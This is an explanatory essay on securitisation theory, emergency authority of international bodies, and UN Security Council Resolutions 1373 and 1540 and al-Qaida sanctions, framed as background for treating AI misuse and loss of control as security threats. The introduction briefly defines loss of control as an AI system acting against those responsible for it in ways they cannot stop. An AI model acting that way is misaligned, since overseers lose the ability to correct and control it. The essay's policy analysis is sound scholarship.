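# Treating AI misuse and loss of control as threats to international security: what authority it could give international bodies over developers and states

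## What it means to treat a risk as a security threat

International organisations get their powers from states, usually slowly and by treaty. Occasionally an organisation has gained new powers much faster because governments had come to see a danger, such as terrorism or a new disease, as a threat to international security. Political scientists call this change in perception securitisation. The relevant law comes mostly from the Charter of the United Nations (UN), its founding treaty, which lets the Security Council give binding orders to member states once it has found a "threat to the peace".

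It is an open question whether two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) could also be treated as threats to international security. AI misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot reliably stop. The theory and law of security threats developed around other dangers.

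### Speaker, threat and audience

Securitization theory comes from researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who became known as the Copenhagen School. In the 1980s many writers wanted to widen the notion of security beyond armies to include the environment, welfare or migration. Ole Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, objected that the word would end up covering everything anyone finds politically desirable. He also doubted that more security is always better. He argued that the word is historically associated with defence and the state, so using it for a problem tends to lead to a defence-style response by the state. Wæver therefore examined what happens when somebody in power calls something a security problem, rather than which dangers are real.

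Wæver's account of security draws on the philosophy of language, where utterances that do something instead of describing it are called speech acts. Saying "I promise" is making a promise, and people place bets and name ships in the same way. Wæver argues that a state's representative who says "security" also performs a speech act, one that moves an issue into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will block the threat. The representative typically claims that the matter is urgent, that the survival of the political community depends on it, that other questions have to wait, and that ordinary means will not be enough.

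*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) developed this into a scheme with named parts. A speaker, usually a minister, a government or someone else with standing, declares a threat to the existence of a "referent object", which is often the state but can also be an economy, a national identity, a species or the planet's climate. The speaker asks for emergency measures that the normal rules of politics would not permit. An audience then has to accept that the threat exists and that the measures are necessary. The audience may be the whole public or a small circle of politicians, officers or business leaders.

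Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, points out that traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does. Yet road safety stays within ordinary politics, where ministers argue over speed limits and budgets, parliaments vote, and the losing side tries again next year. Since September 2001 governments have presented terrorism as a danger to society itself, and publics have accepted large surveillance programmes, the suspension of civil rights and long wars. An issue with a small death toll can leave ordinary politics if the right people present it as such a danger and others believe them, and a death toll is not enough by itself. The theory does not imply that terrorism is harmless, or that a government which speaks this way is lying.

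Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the attempt to have an issue treated as a security threat a securitising move. It becomes securitisation only when the audience accepts it, and audiences sometimes refuse. Wæver's example is the fall of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades those governments had treated demands for change as threats to the existing order, with allied tanks in reserve. In 1989 the call to order stopped working, and Wæver locates the failure inside the ruling circle, where nobody wanted to issue it any longer. He adds that a failed move damages the speaker's general authority, because the speaker has staked it on fending off one particular challenge.

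The theory is weak on how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim that something is a security threat. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a lasting division between "philosophical" and "sociological" readings, which roughly differ over whether the force of securitisation lies in the act of speaking or in who speaks, to whom and with what standing. Acceptance is easier to identify in the Security Council, where fifteen governments vote in public on a text that records what they accepted. It becomes harder to identify again when the other members of the UN have to act on the result.

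Wæver preferred "less security, more politics". He would rather see leaders turn threats back into ordinary problems, which he calls desecuritisation, than add new threats to the list. Many people disagree. Critical Legal Thinking reports the view that the climate crisis is so dire that somebody ought to securitise it, since nothing else will raise the necessary resources. Wæver anticipated this argument and granted that the security label mobilises people, but replied that environmental damage is mostly unintended, while the practice of security developed around contests of will between states trying to overpower one another. A danger with no enemy behind it fits that practice badly, which matters for any attempt to bring epidemics, the climate or a technical accident before a security body.

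### From states to international bodies

*WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014), a study of the World Health Organization (WHO), distinguishes the acceptance of a threat from emergency rule, which much of this literature assumed would follow. Securitisation changes how people understand an issue. Which powers anyone gains as a result is a separate matter of law and institutions, and people can dispute those powers without denying the danger. An audience might agree that a disease threatens everybody and still insist that ministers deal with it under the existing public health statute.

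The older theory also tied emergency rule to the state. It draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the moment when the normal legal order stops applying. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that international organisations can come to make such decisions too. When a danger crosses borders and time is short, governments turn to a body that already has a central office, expert staff and a reputation for neutrality. That body may then gain the authority to decide that an emergency exists and to say what governments should do about it.

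An international organisation that treats a risk as a security threat still mostly depends on deference, meaning that states follow its decisions because they accept its right to make them. It does not gain a police force, so it cannot enforce a curfew as a government can. Its power is weaker than a government's, but it is real. When it declares an emergency, it sets the agenda for everyone else, and its recommendations make some national responses look responsible and others reckless. For example, a health minister who ignores a global alert has to explain her decision if people die.

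Because an international organisation depends on deference, it is also limited in which states it can offend. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, treats at least the implicit consent of the most powerful member states as necessary for emergency powers at this level. Strong states can withdraw money or question the organisation's authority, and they usually dominate decisions in bodies made up of governments. For the same reason, he expects the heaviest burdens to fall on states that had little say. However, officials sometimes assume such powers on their own initiative, as the WHO's staff did against SARS in 2003, and powerful governments merely tolerate it. At other times, governments use an organisation's officials to impose what they want on a third state.

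Some scholars reject the vocabulary of exception. In the forum that Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021) published as *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, the political scientist Astrid Séville argues that nothing in the recent history of established democracies resembles the state of exception Schmitt described. No crisis suspended all existing law, and German institutions proved robust during the Covid-19 pandemic. She prefers to speak of crises. Her objection counts against the grander language more than against the observation that an organisation can gain a good deal of discretion while most of the law stays in force. The cases discussed here are of that milder kind.

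### Authority leaps and what becomes of them

Kreuder-Sonnen calls such a gain an authority leap, an abrupt expansion of an international body's powers that the body or its members justify by pointing to an emergency. The body's authority expands sideways when it takes on functions that belong to other institutions, as when an executive organ begins to make general laws. It expands downwards when the body cuts into the rights of those it governs, such as the sovereignty of states or the right of individuals to a hearing.

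Kreuder-Sonnen's example from finance shows the mechanism outside the security field. The treaties of the European Union limited the European Central Bank to monetary policy aimed at stable prices and barred it from lending to governments. When several eurozone states came close to default after 2010, the bank started two programmes for buying government debt and so became, on his reading, the lender of last resort that the treaties had ruled out. It also attached conditions to its help, which gave it a say over national economic policy, a power the treaties reserve to the member states. Its president at the time, Jean-Claude Trichet, spoke openly of an exceptional intervention in exceptional circumstances. Most eurozone governments, including Germany's, privately supported the bank.

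A leap is public and has support from above, unlike mission creep, the slower and more familiar way in which organisations outgrow their mandates. In one account of creep, officials exploit vague wording and poor supervision to take small steps that their member states do not want and may not notice. In another, a bureaucracy habitually defines problems so that the solution always requires more of its own work. Neither account fits the central bank, which had to act visibly to calm the markets and did what its strongest members wanted. Closer supervision by member states is therefore a remedy for creep, but it does little about a leap that those states favour.

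An international body's emergency powers can become a permanent part of its authority (a ratchet effect) or be reversed or limited later (a rollback effect). The euro crisis produced a ratchet effect. Governments agreed in 2011 to amend the EU treaty to allow a permanent rescue fund, and in 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fund against a challenge by an Irish parliamentarian. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks ratchets are more likely than rollbacks, mainly because the states that gained from the new powers also hold the votes needed to repeal them, although courts have sometimes pushed for rollback in cases about sanctions on named individuals.

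He acknowledges that his evidence has limits. He chose three organisations (the Security Council, the WHO and the European Union) because a leap had taken place in each and because they were as different from one another as possible. That is a good way to show that the pattern occurs in very different settings, but it cannot show how often an emergency produces a leap, and he notes that many cross-border crises have produced none. It also cannot show how often powers roll back, even though all three cases were ratchets. He describes the trend as a matter of probability, not a law of institutions.

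Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen add a further effect, the emergency trap. Whereas a ratchet keeps an existing power in place, the trap makes it easier and more tempting to use existing emergency powers to declare another emergency. Nobody needs to invent a procedure or seek a mandate. Officials who hold the power come under pressure to use it whenever something alarming appears, because they will take the blame if they wait, and each use confirms the importance of their office. Parliaments, courts and the press push back against national governments, but international organisations face much less of this resistance. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on the WHO's handling of two outbreaks. An organisation that finds it easier to raise the alarm may also simply be better prepared, and an observer cannot tell which explanation is right from one or two alarms.

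The same paper proposes constitutional containment, which limits emergency powers through legal checks without disputing that the threat exists. The rules might, for instance, let one organ declare the emergency and another choose the measures, or require an independent review afterwards. Containment could help where the Copenhagen School's advice to talk a threat down may fail because nobody listens, or may be mistaken because the threat is real. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a temporary emergency measure can be legitimate if it is a last resort and does more good than harm, but that a permanent transfer of power needs some form of democratic approval, which an emergency cannot provide.

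### What the UN Charter allows

Chapter VII of the UN Charter is the closest thing any international organisation has to a written emergency constitution. Kreuder-Sonnen makes this comparison, while noting that neither diplomats nor most lawyers think of the chapter that way. The Security Council, which uses the chapter, has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Eight of the Charter's articles matter most here.

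| Article | The rule in plain words |
|---|---|
| 2(7) | The UN may not intervene in matters that are essentially a state's own affair. This does not stand in the way of enforcement measures under Chapter VII. |
| 24 | Member states give the Council the main responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. |
| 25 | Member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. |
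| 27 | A decision needs nine votes. Except on procedure, a single vote against it by a permanent member defeats it. |
| 39 | The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and recommends or decides what to do. |
| 41 | The Council may order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. |
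| 42 | If those measures would not suffice, or have not sufficed, the Council may take military action. |
| 103 | Where a state's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under another treaty, the Charter prevails. |

The UN Security Council must make a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it can use its powers under Articles 41 and 42. Until then, Article 2(7) protects a state's domestic affairs. After the finding, the Council can order measures that reach far into matters governments normally settle at home, from banking rules to export licences. Under Articles 25 and 103, a state must obey those orders even if it voted against them or had no seat on the Council, and it cannot use a trade agreement as an excuse. Under ordinary international law, by contrast, a state is normally free to stay out of a treaty it dislikes.

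The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace and leaves the Security Council to decide what counts as one. In the Copenhagen School's terms, a draft resolution that declares such a threat is a securitising move, and the Council is the audience that accepts or rejects it by voting. The legal test is looser than the School's, because Article 39 does not require a threat to anyone's survival or an imminent danger. The real constraint is political, and the Council has used its discretion unevenly. It accepted the 2014 Ebola epidemic as a threat to the peace but has not accepted climate change in itself as one.

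When the UN Security Council "decides" under Chapter VII that states shall do something, they must do it, whereas "calls upon" or "encourages" usually signals a request. The drafters of the UN Charter expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no state has ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises governments to use force with their own armies, so it can exercise its strongest power only if some of them volunteer.

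Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. Each can therefore block binding measures against itself, its allies or its industries. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member with doubts can let a text pass without endorsing it. Seven elected members can together block a draft by withholding their votes, because it needs nine to pass. The veto is also one reason that powers the Council has taken are hard to reverse. A resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council adopts another to end it, and any permanent member can veto that second resolution.

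The Council's orders go to states. A bank, a shipping line or a frontier developer (a company or other body that trains the most capable AI models) is not a member of the UN and has made no promise under Article 25. A resolution reaches such a company mainly through national law. The Council decides that states must forbid or require something, each government passes a statute or regulation, and the company answers to its own country's regulators and courts. Even when the Council puts a particular firm on a sanctions list, banks freeze its accounts because national law, or EU law in the European Union, requires it. Governments have some freedom in writing these rules, and they differ greatly in how well they enforce them. Where a state has no such law or does not apply it, the Council can only put pressure on the state, because it has no inspectorate or court of its own with general power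 over the company.

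## Duties for every state: the resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction

Before 2001 the Security Council generally used Chapter VII to deal with one country or one war at a time. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, for example, it ordered every state to stop trading with Iraq, but the order targeted one government and was meant to reverse one invasion. Resolution 1373 of 2001, on terrorism, and Resolution 1540 of 2004, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private hands, instead require every state to change its own laws, whether or not it is involved in a conflict. Neither resolution has an end date. Lawyers call such resolutions legislative because they resemble a statute more than an order against a wrongdoer.

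### Resolution 1373 on terrorism

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), a press release from the same evening, fairly described the resolution as wide-ranging.

The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) makes the finding that Article 39 requires, that the September attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security. The Council thereby extended its finding from one attack to all international terrorism, in any country and at any time. Such a threat has no borders and no obvious end, which helps to explain why the duties that follow are also unlimited in place and time.

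Paragraph 1 deals with money. States must make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts. The offence is complete if people intend the money for such acts or know that it will pay for them, so prosecutors need not wait for an attack. States must also freeze "without delay" the assets of anyone who commits, attempts or assists terrorist acts, of companies that such people own or control, and of anyone acting on their behalf. Everyone on a state's territory must be under a legal ban on giving such people money or financial services. The resolution contains no list of names, so each government works out for itself whose accounts to freeze. (The Council's lists of named suspects belong to a separate sanctions system.)

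The duties in paragraph 2 go well beyond finance. A state may not support people involved in terrorism, actively or passively, and must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts. It must treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, with punishments to match, and bring the perpetrators to justice. It must also help other states with their criminal investigations, pass on early warnings, and control its borders and identity papers well enough to stop terrorists from moving about. The safe haven duty applies equally to states that no terrorist has ever visited, although its wording fitted the circumstances of 2001, when the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaida in Afghanistan.

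In paragraph 3 the Council moved from "decides" to the weaker "calls upon", urging states to share intelligence and join the treaties on terrorism, including a 1999 convention against terrorist financing. A government could therefore stay out of that convention but still had to make terrorist financing a crime. The resolution mentions human rights only once, also in paragraph 3, in a clause that asks states to check, before granting refugee status, that an asylum-seeker has not taken part in terrorism.

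The Council did not define terrorism. Leaving the term open probably made a quick agreement easier, because governments have long disagreed about armed movements that some of them support. As a result, each state defines terrorism through its own criminal law. A government can prosecute separatists or dissidents as terrorists and present this as obedience to the Council, or it can leave out an armed group it favours. In either case it can claim to comply, and the resolution contains no definition to check that claim against.

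The Council created a committee of all fifteen of its members, now known as the Counter-Terrorism Committee, to monitor how states carry out these duties. The Council called on every state to report to the committee within 90 days, and after that on a timetable set by the committee. The resolution gives the committee no power to punish a state that does little, although the Council said it was determined to take "all necessary steps" to secure full implementation.

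At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Angola's ambassador described Resolution 1373 as an unprecedented step that brought into force legislation binding all states. In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, the resolution was a sideways authority leap. Because it has no end date and any permanent member can veto a repeal, it was also likely to have a ratchet effect, making the new authority hard to reverse.

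### Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction

The next general law took longer. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, the five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for five months. Britain's delegate listed the reasons for alarm: Osama bin Laden had called it a duty to obtain nuclear weapons, al-Qaida had trained recruits to use poisons, a sarin attack had struck the Tokyo metro, and someone had sent anthrax in the United States in 2001. Pakistan had recently broken up a smuggling network that involved its own nationals.

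The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention already dealt with these weapons, but they bind only the states that join them and concentrate on what governments do. The sponsors of the new resolution wanted rules about terrorists and smugglers that applied everywhere.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) affirms in its preamble that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security. As in 2001, the finding covers a type of danger rather than a specific event, so no group had to be about to use such a weapon. The main binding duties are in the first three operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that follow the preamble).

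Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting any non-State actor that tries to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use such a weapon. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of these things, attempting them, or helping or financing someone else who does.

Paragraph 3 affects ordinary economic life the most. It requires each state to set up domestic controls over the weapons and the materials that go into them. The state must account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. It must also protect them physically, police its borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports. The export controls must cover transit through the state's ports, re-export, and the financing and transport of shipments. They must also include checks on who will eventually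 use the goods, and criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Whom these paragraphs affect depends on a footnote with three definitions. It defines a "non-State actor" as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition applies regardless of motive or size, so it covers a respectable chemicals company that ships a controlled substance without permission as well as a terrorist cell. It excludes government weapons laboratories and contractors working lawfully for them, so the resolution does not restrict the nuclear powers' arsenals.

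"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or included on a national control list. The Council relied on lists that others keep instead of writing its own, so the duty can extend to new technology when someone updates a list, without a new vote. But some of the "arrangements" are groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. Pakistan objected that these groups' lists could not be imposed on non-members. The final wording does not settle which lists apply to which states.

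The third definition, "means of delivery", covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry such weapons. Iran pointed out that the definition omits fighter aircraft, but the Council did not change it.

Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution that conflicts with or alters the rights and duties of parties to the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the two agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. This clause matters legally because Article 103 would otherwise put the resolution above the treaties in any conflict.

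Most of the remaining paragraphs are requests or offers. In them, the Council invited richer states to help poorer ones with legal drafting and equipment, encouraged states to draw up national control lists, and asked governments to explain the new rules to industry and the public. In paragraph 4, it set up the 1540 Committee, another committee of all fifteen Council members, for no more than two years and called for a first report from each state within six months.

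### How a duty on states reaches a company

Both resolutions bind companies only through national law. Suppose a firm makes freeze-dryers, which vaccine producers need but which could also help someone prepare a biological agent. Its government, acting on paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, puts certain models on a control list. A statute then requires a licence for every export of those models, and the licensing office asks who will use the machine and for what. Customs officers check shipments against licences. The bank that finances the sale and the shipping line that carries the goods also have duties, because the Council included financing and transport in the controls. A manager who ships without a licence can face a fine or prison.

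Resolution 1373 works in the same way for banks, through the national offence of terrorist financing and the national power to freeze accounts.

In the 2004 debate, France's ambassador said that the Council sets the goals and each state remains free to define the penalties, regulations and practical measures. That freedom made the resolution easier for parliaments to accept. It also means that the same freeze-dryer may need a licence in one country but not in the next, because "appropriate" and "effective", two words Switzerland complained about, have no agreed standard.

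A law of this kind can reach far beyond the arms trade. South Africa warned that hospitals, laboratories, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres might all have to comply, because they handle materials with both peaceful and military uses. It also doubted that lists would catch the right people, arguing that a terrorist group was unlikely to apply for an export licence under its own name and would use a front company instead. A licensing officer can stop such a sale only if intelligence services tell her who is really buying. If so, an export law depends heavily on information-sharing, which the resolution covers only through general calls for cooperation.

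### The open debate of April 2004

Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for a public debate before the vote, and the Council held one on 22 April 2004. Thirty-six states from outside the Council asked to take part. The Philippines, an elected member, made the democratic case for hearing them: "Those who are bound should be heard." *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, the United Nations' press summary of the day, captures the mood in its headline. Hardly anyone disputed the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons, but delegates argued over who should write the rules and what else the text might permit.

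Many speakers feared that the draft might permit force. The invasion of Iraq was only a year old, and its supporters had justified it by pointing to weapons of mass destruction and earlier Council resolutions. Cuba worried that some power would treat a text under Chapter VII as advance permission to attack, or to stop ships at sea. The sponsors each denied this. Britain's delegate said that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision, and the American delegate said that the draft was not about enforcement. The sponsors said they were using Chapter VII to make the duties binding and to show how seriously the Council took the threat.

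The sponsors had already made some concessions. They had deleted a reference to interdiction (intercepting shipments) at China's request and added a mention of disarmament to the preamble. Delegates asked for many more changes and got some of them.

| What states asked for | Who asked | What the Council adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A committee that lasts longer than the six months in the draft | Canada, Chile, Germany, the United Kingdom, the European Union | Up to two years |
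| Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs only | Algeria, Benin, Brazil | Chapter VII for the whole resolution |
| An explicit statement that the text includes no enforcement action | Chile | No such statement |
| A list of the items that states must control | Peru, South Africa | No list, but encouragement to draw up national ones |
| A temporary arrangement | Egypt, Nigeria, Switzerland | Duties without an end date, and a committee with one |
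| Access to national courts for people who say the measures violated their rights | Sweden | Nothing on this point |
| Disarmament in the operative paragraphs as well as the preamble | Austria, the Non-Aligned Movement | Disarmament in the preamble only |

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously at its 4956th meeting, six days after the debate. According to the meeting record, Pakistan's delegate endorsed the central aim and thanked the sponsors for their efforts. He also recalled that some provisions of the draft had raised concerns "of a systemic nature", as well as concerns arising from Pakistan's position as a state with nuclear weapons.

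The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that the final version met many of the concerns but some distrust remained, perhaps more about the process than the outcome. That seems a little generous to the text. The doubters got much of what they wanted on duration and respect for the treaties, but the promise that the resolution does not authorise force rests on delegates' spoken statements. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), however, read the text as its sponsors did, as a binding resolution that does not authorise force.

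### Whether the Council may make general laws

Egypt's ambassador objected on legal grounds. According to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon session, he said that the Charter "does not give the Council legislative authority" and that the Council's task is to safeguard the Charter and monitor compliance with it. On this view, the Council works like a police force, acting against a particular danger and stopping when it has passed. He added that a body whose work is temporary and immediate by nature is badly placed to design lasting arrangements. Benin similarly understood Chapter VII as a set of tools against imminent threats to one or more states, for use once peaceful settlement has failed. Pakistan concluded that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction might be a real threat, but not an imminent one, and so not a threat to the peace within the meaning of Article 39.

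Other delegates raised the issue of consent. Indonesia argued that legal obligations can arise only voluntarily. Every state can take part in a treaty negotiation and refuse to sign, but 176 of the UN's 191 members at that time had no vote on Resolution 1540. India said that it would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. It also feared for the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where all members sit, and asked who would monitor the monitors. Pakistan found the Council especially unsuitable for this subject because the five states with vetoes there have nuclear weapons themselves. Nepal urged the Council not to become "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Mexico worried about the precedent for other new issues on the world's agenda.

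These arguments vary in strength. Pakistan's reading adds a condition, imminence, that Article 39 lacks. The measures listed in Article 41, such as cutting off trade, are examples of what the Council may order, not a complete list. Every member agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so Indonesia's argument about consent works only if that agreement covered orders about particular dangers but not general laws. That is the point in dispute, and the text of the Charter does not settle it. The objection about who sits on the Council is more about fairness than law, and nobody in the debate really answered it.

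Several doubters also proposed dropping Chapter VII. Algeria, Brazil and Jordan pointed out that the Council's decisions bind all members under Article 25 even without it. The change would have removed the hint of force, but it would not have met the objection, because the Council would still have been acting as a legislator.

Supporters of the resolution rarely denied that the Council was making law. Spain's ambassador said it was legislating for the entire international community. Their main defence was that treaty law had a gap and that closing it by treaty would take too long. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but said that negotiations could take years and that time was short. Britain did not want urgent controls to depend on the length or success of such talks. Russia argued that the Council was obliged as well as entitled to act, and cited a 1995 resolution on security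 assurances to states facing nuclear attack. That precedent is weak because, by Russia's own description, the 1995 text was about assurances and did not require all states to rewrite their criminal law.

The size of the gap is less clear. Pakistan maintained that the three weapons treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation, and Argentina did not think a new danger proved that the law had a gap. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, accepted that the draft could help fill gaps concerning non-State actors. New Zealand gave the clearest example, pointing out that a few states had deliberately stayed outside the weapons treaties and that a resolution could bind them where a new treaty could not.

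Supporters can also point to the vote, since Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan all criticised the draft and all voted for the resolution. But their votes accepted one law in an emergency and do not amount to a general licence for the Council to legislate. Algeria had said in the debate that the Charter gives the Council no such mandate, and that Algeria could accept the Council's role only as an exception, given the urgency and the absence of binding standards. The Philippines also spoke of an exceptional measure, Switzerland, South Korea and Liechtenstein used much the same language, and Japan urged caution.

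States' later conduct gives the resolution firmer support. Practice that members accept over many years can settle what a treaty means, as happened with the rule that an abstention is not a veto. The 1540 Committee (2025) told the Council that 185 of the 193 member states had reported on their measures by November 2025. Since the Non-Aligned Movement has more than a hundred members, most of the states for which it voiced doubts in 2004 must be among them. The Council has also routinely renewed the committee's mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records a first extension of two years in April 2006. In 2022 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which, according to the UAE Mission to the UN, was led by Mexico and renewed the mandate for ten years. India, then an elected member, also voted for it. Both Mexico and India had been among the states that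 warned most clearly against the Council's lawmaking.

Such acquiescence is limited evidence, because a state may cooperate without conceding the legal point. Filing a report takes little effort, while open refusal would associate a government with suspected proliferators. The conditions that made the law acceptable have also partly lapsed. Egypt, Nigeria and Switzerland wanted a provisional measure, and the Non-Aligned Movement hoped for an eventual negotiated treaty. More than twenty years later, Resolution 1540 is still in force and has no expiry date, while the mandate of the committee that monitors it runs to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. South Korea had advised at the outset against giving the resolution and its monitoring body different lifespans.

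### Reports, laws and results

The committee produces a lot of information about compliance. Besides the national reports, it keeps a "matrix" for each state, a standard table of the laws and enforcement measures the state has for each duty. It held comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, according to its chair's open briefing (2025), and has given the Council annual reviews since 2012. Another comprehensive review is due in 2027, and UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that work on updating the matrices has begun.

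Nearly all states have reported to the 1540 Committee at least once, but follow-up reporting and planning are much less common. In August 2025 the Committee counted 539 reports, fewer than three per reporting state in over two decades. Eight states had never reported, down from 17 at the time of an earlier review. Only two states sent additional information during the latest reporting period. By June 2026, according to UNODA, 157 states had named an official as their point of contact, but the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a press summary from 2025, lists only 48 states with national action plans.

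These numbers show that governments have taken the resolution seriously enough to answer letters, appoint officials and describe their laws, but they do not measure how often a state refused a dangerous export, caught a smuggler or improved laboratory security because of it. A matrix can record that a state has a statute and an enforcement agency without showing whether the agency inspects any factories.

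It is also hard to know which laws the resolution caused, because several states already had such laws. Argentina told the Council in 2004 that it had already taken on and implemented the obligations in the draft, and Pakistan said that it could readily fulfil the first three paragraphs. Singapore's statute on strategic goods took effect in January 2003, more than a year before the vote, and Singapore had already intercepted several shipments that could have been used to make chemical weapons or missiles. An accurate entry for any of these countries in a matrix today would therefore be little evidence of what the Council achieved. The effect should be largest in states that had no such laws in 2004, and a serious test would compare their inspections, licence refusals and prosecutions before and after the resolution. The committee's published counts do not provide that comparison.

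In 2004, long before these figures accumulated, India complained that Resolution 1373 and an older sanctions resolution had already led to repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy "without commensurate results on the ground". India was also warning against the Council's growing role as a lawmaker, so it was not a neutral evaluator. But it had suffered terrorism and had good reason to want Resolution 1373 to work. Its complaint also fits a system in which the Council can immediately tell when a state hasn't filed a report but can hardly tell when it isn't patrolling its borders.

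Some states may do little because they lack the means. Kazakhstan warned in the 2004 debate that countries with long borders would need equipment to detect weapon components, and Nepal expected many states to lack the resources for the new duties. In the 2025 summary, the United Nations reports 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. The committee was short of people to handle them, and its chair stressed the need to fill vacancies in its group of experts. The UK government has also called for the committee and its experts to be able to function properly. Chatham House had predicted in 2004 that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supporting states could get it implemented worldwide. On the available record, the Council got legislation and reports from most of the world within a few years, faster than any treaty would have. It is unknown whether this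 kept any terrorist group from obtaining a weapon.

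## Sanctions on named persons and companies, and the courts that pushed back

Resolution 1373 left each government to decide whose accounts to freeze. For people suspected of links with al-Qaida, the Security Council also made that choice itself. One of its committees kept a list of individuals, charities and companies, and every state had to freeze the assets of everyone on it. The people on the list had nobody to complain to, but some of them sued in Europe and won. The Council then accepted limits on its power to list people and companies that it never accepted on its general laws.

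### How a name got onto the list

The list grew out of an attempt to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged with bombing two US embassies in East Africa. Resolution 1267 of October 1999 demanded that they surrender him, imposed sanctions on Taliban aircraft and froze Taliban funds. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the 1267 committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, to keep a list of them. After the Taliban lost power, a resolution of January 2002 dropped the link to Afghanistan and let the committee list anyone in the world whom it considered an associate of al-Qaida, with no end date.

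Any state could propose a name. In the months after September 2001 most proposals came from the United States, and few governments wanted to oppose them. The committee circulated each proposal and added the name if no member objected within a deadline, which was at first 48 hours. The proposing state did not have to show anyone the intelligence behind its suspicion, and some early proposals contained little more than a name and a short accusation. Delegates from small elected members therefore had two days to find a reason to object, usually with no information of their own. The Council did not require a written statement of case with every proposal until 2005.

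A listing brings an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The freeze covers bank accounts, wages and property, and forbids anyone else to give the person money. Since December 2002 states have been able to release funds for food, rent, medicine and lawyers, subject to the committee's control. Companies have no equivalent exemption. A listed company cannot pay staff or take payments, so it usually stops trading. Al Barakaat, a network through which Somalis abroad sent money to their families, was listed in November 2001.

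The freeze is legally a preventive measure, not a punishment, so the committee needs no conviction or even a criminal charge. But it has no end date and can last longer than most prison sentences. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) records that in May 2026 the committee removed two Pakistani men born in the 1930s, whom it had listed in December 2001. Both had reportedly died, and the committee had reviewed each entry three times since 2010. A third man had reportedly died in a drone strike in 2012.

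At first, listed people had no way to appeal. The committee did not hear them before listing them, understandably, since a warning would have let them move their money, but it did not hear them afterwards either. Only a government could request a removal, and the committee had to agree unanimously, so a member that had proposed a name could block its removal. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and no national court has jurisdiction over the Council. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), Kreuder-Sonnen notes that Canada's Federal Court compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial* in 2009. By then, listed people could write to a "focal point", an office the Council had created in 2006, but it only forwarded their letters to the governments concerned.

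### The Kadi cases

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went on the UN sanctions list in October 2001. Two days later the European Commission added him to an EU regulation that applied directly in every member state. Kadi denied any involvement in terrorism and asked the EU courts to annul the regulation, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The Al Barakaat foundation in Sweden brought a parallel case.

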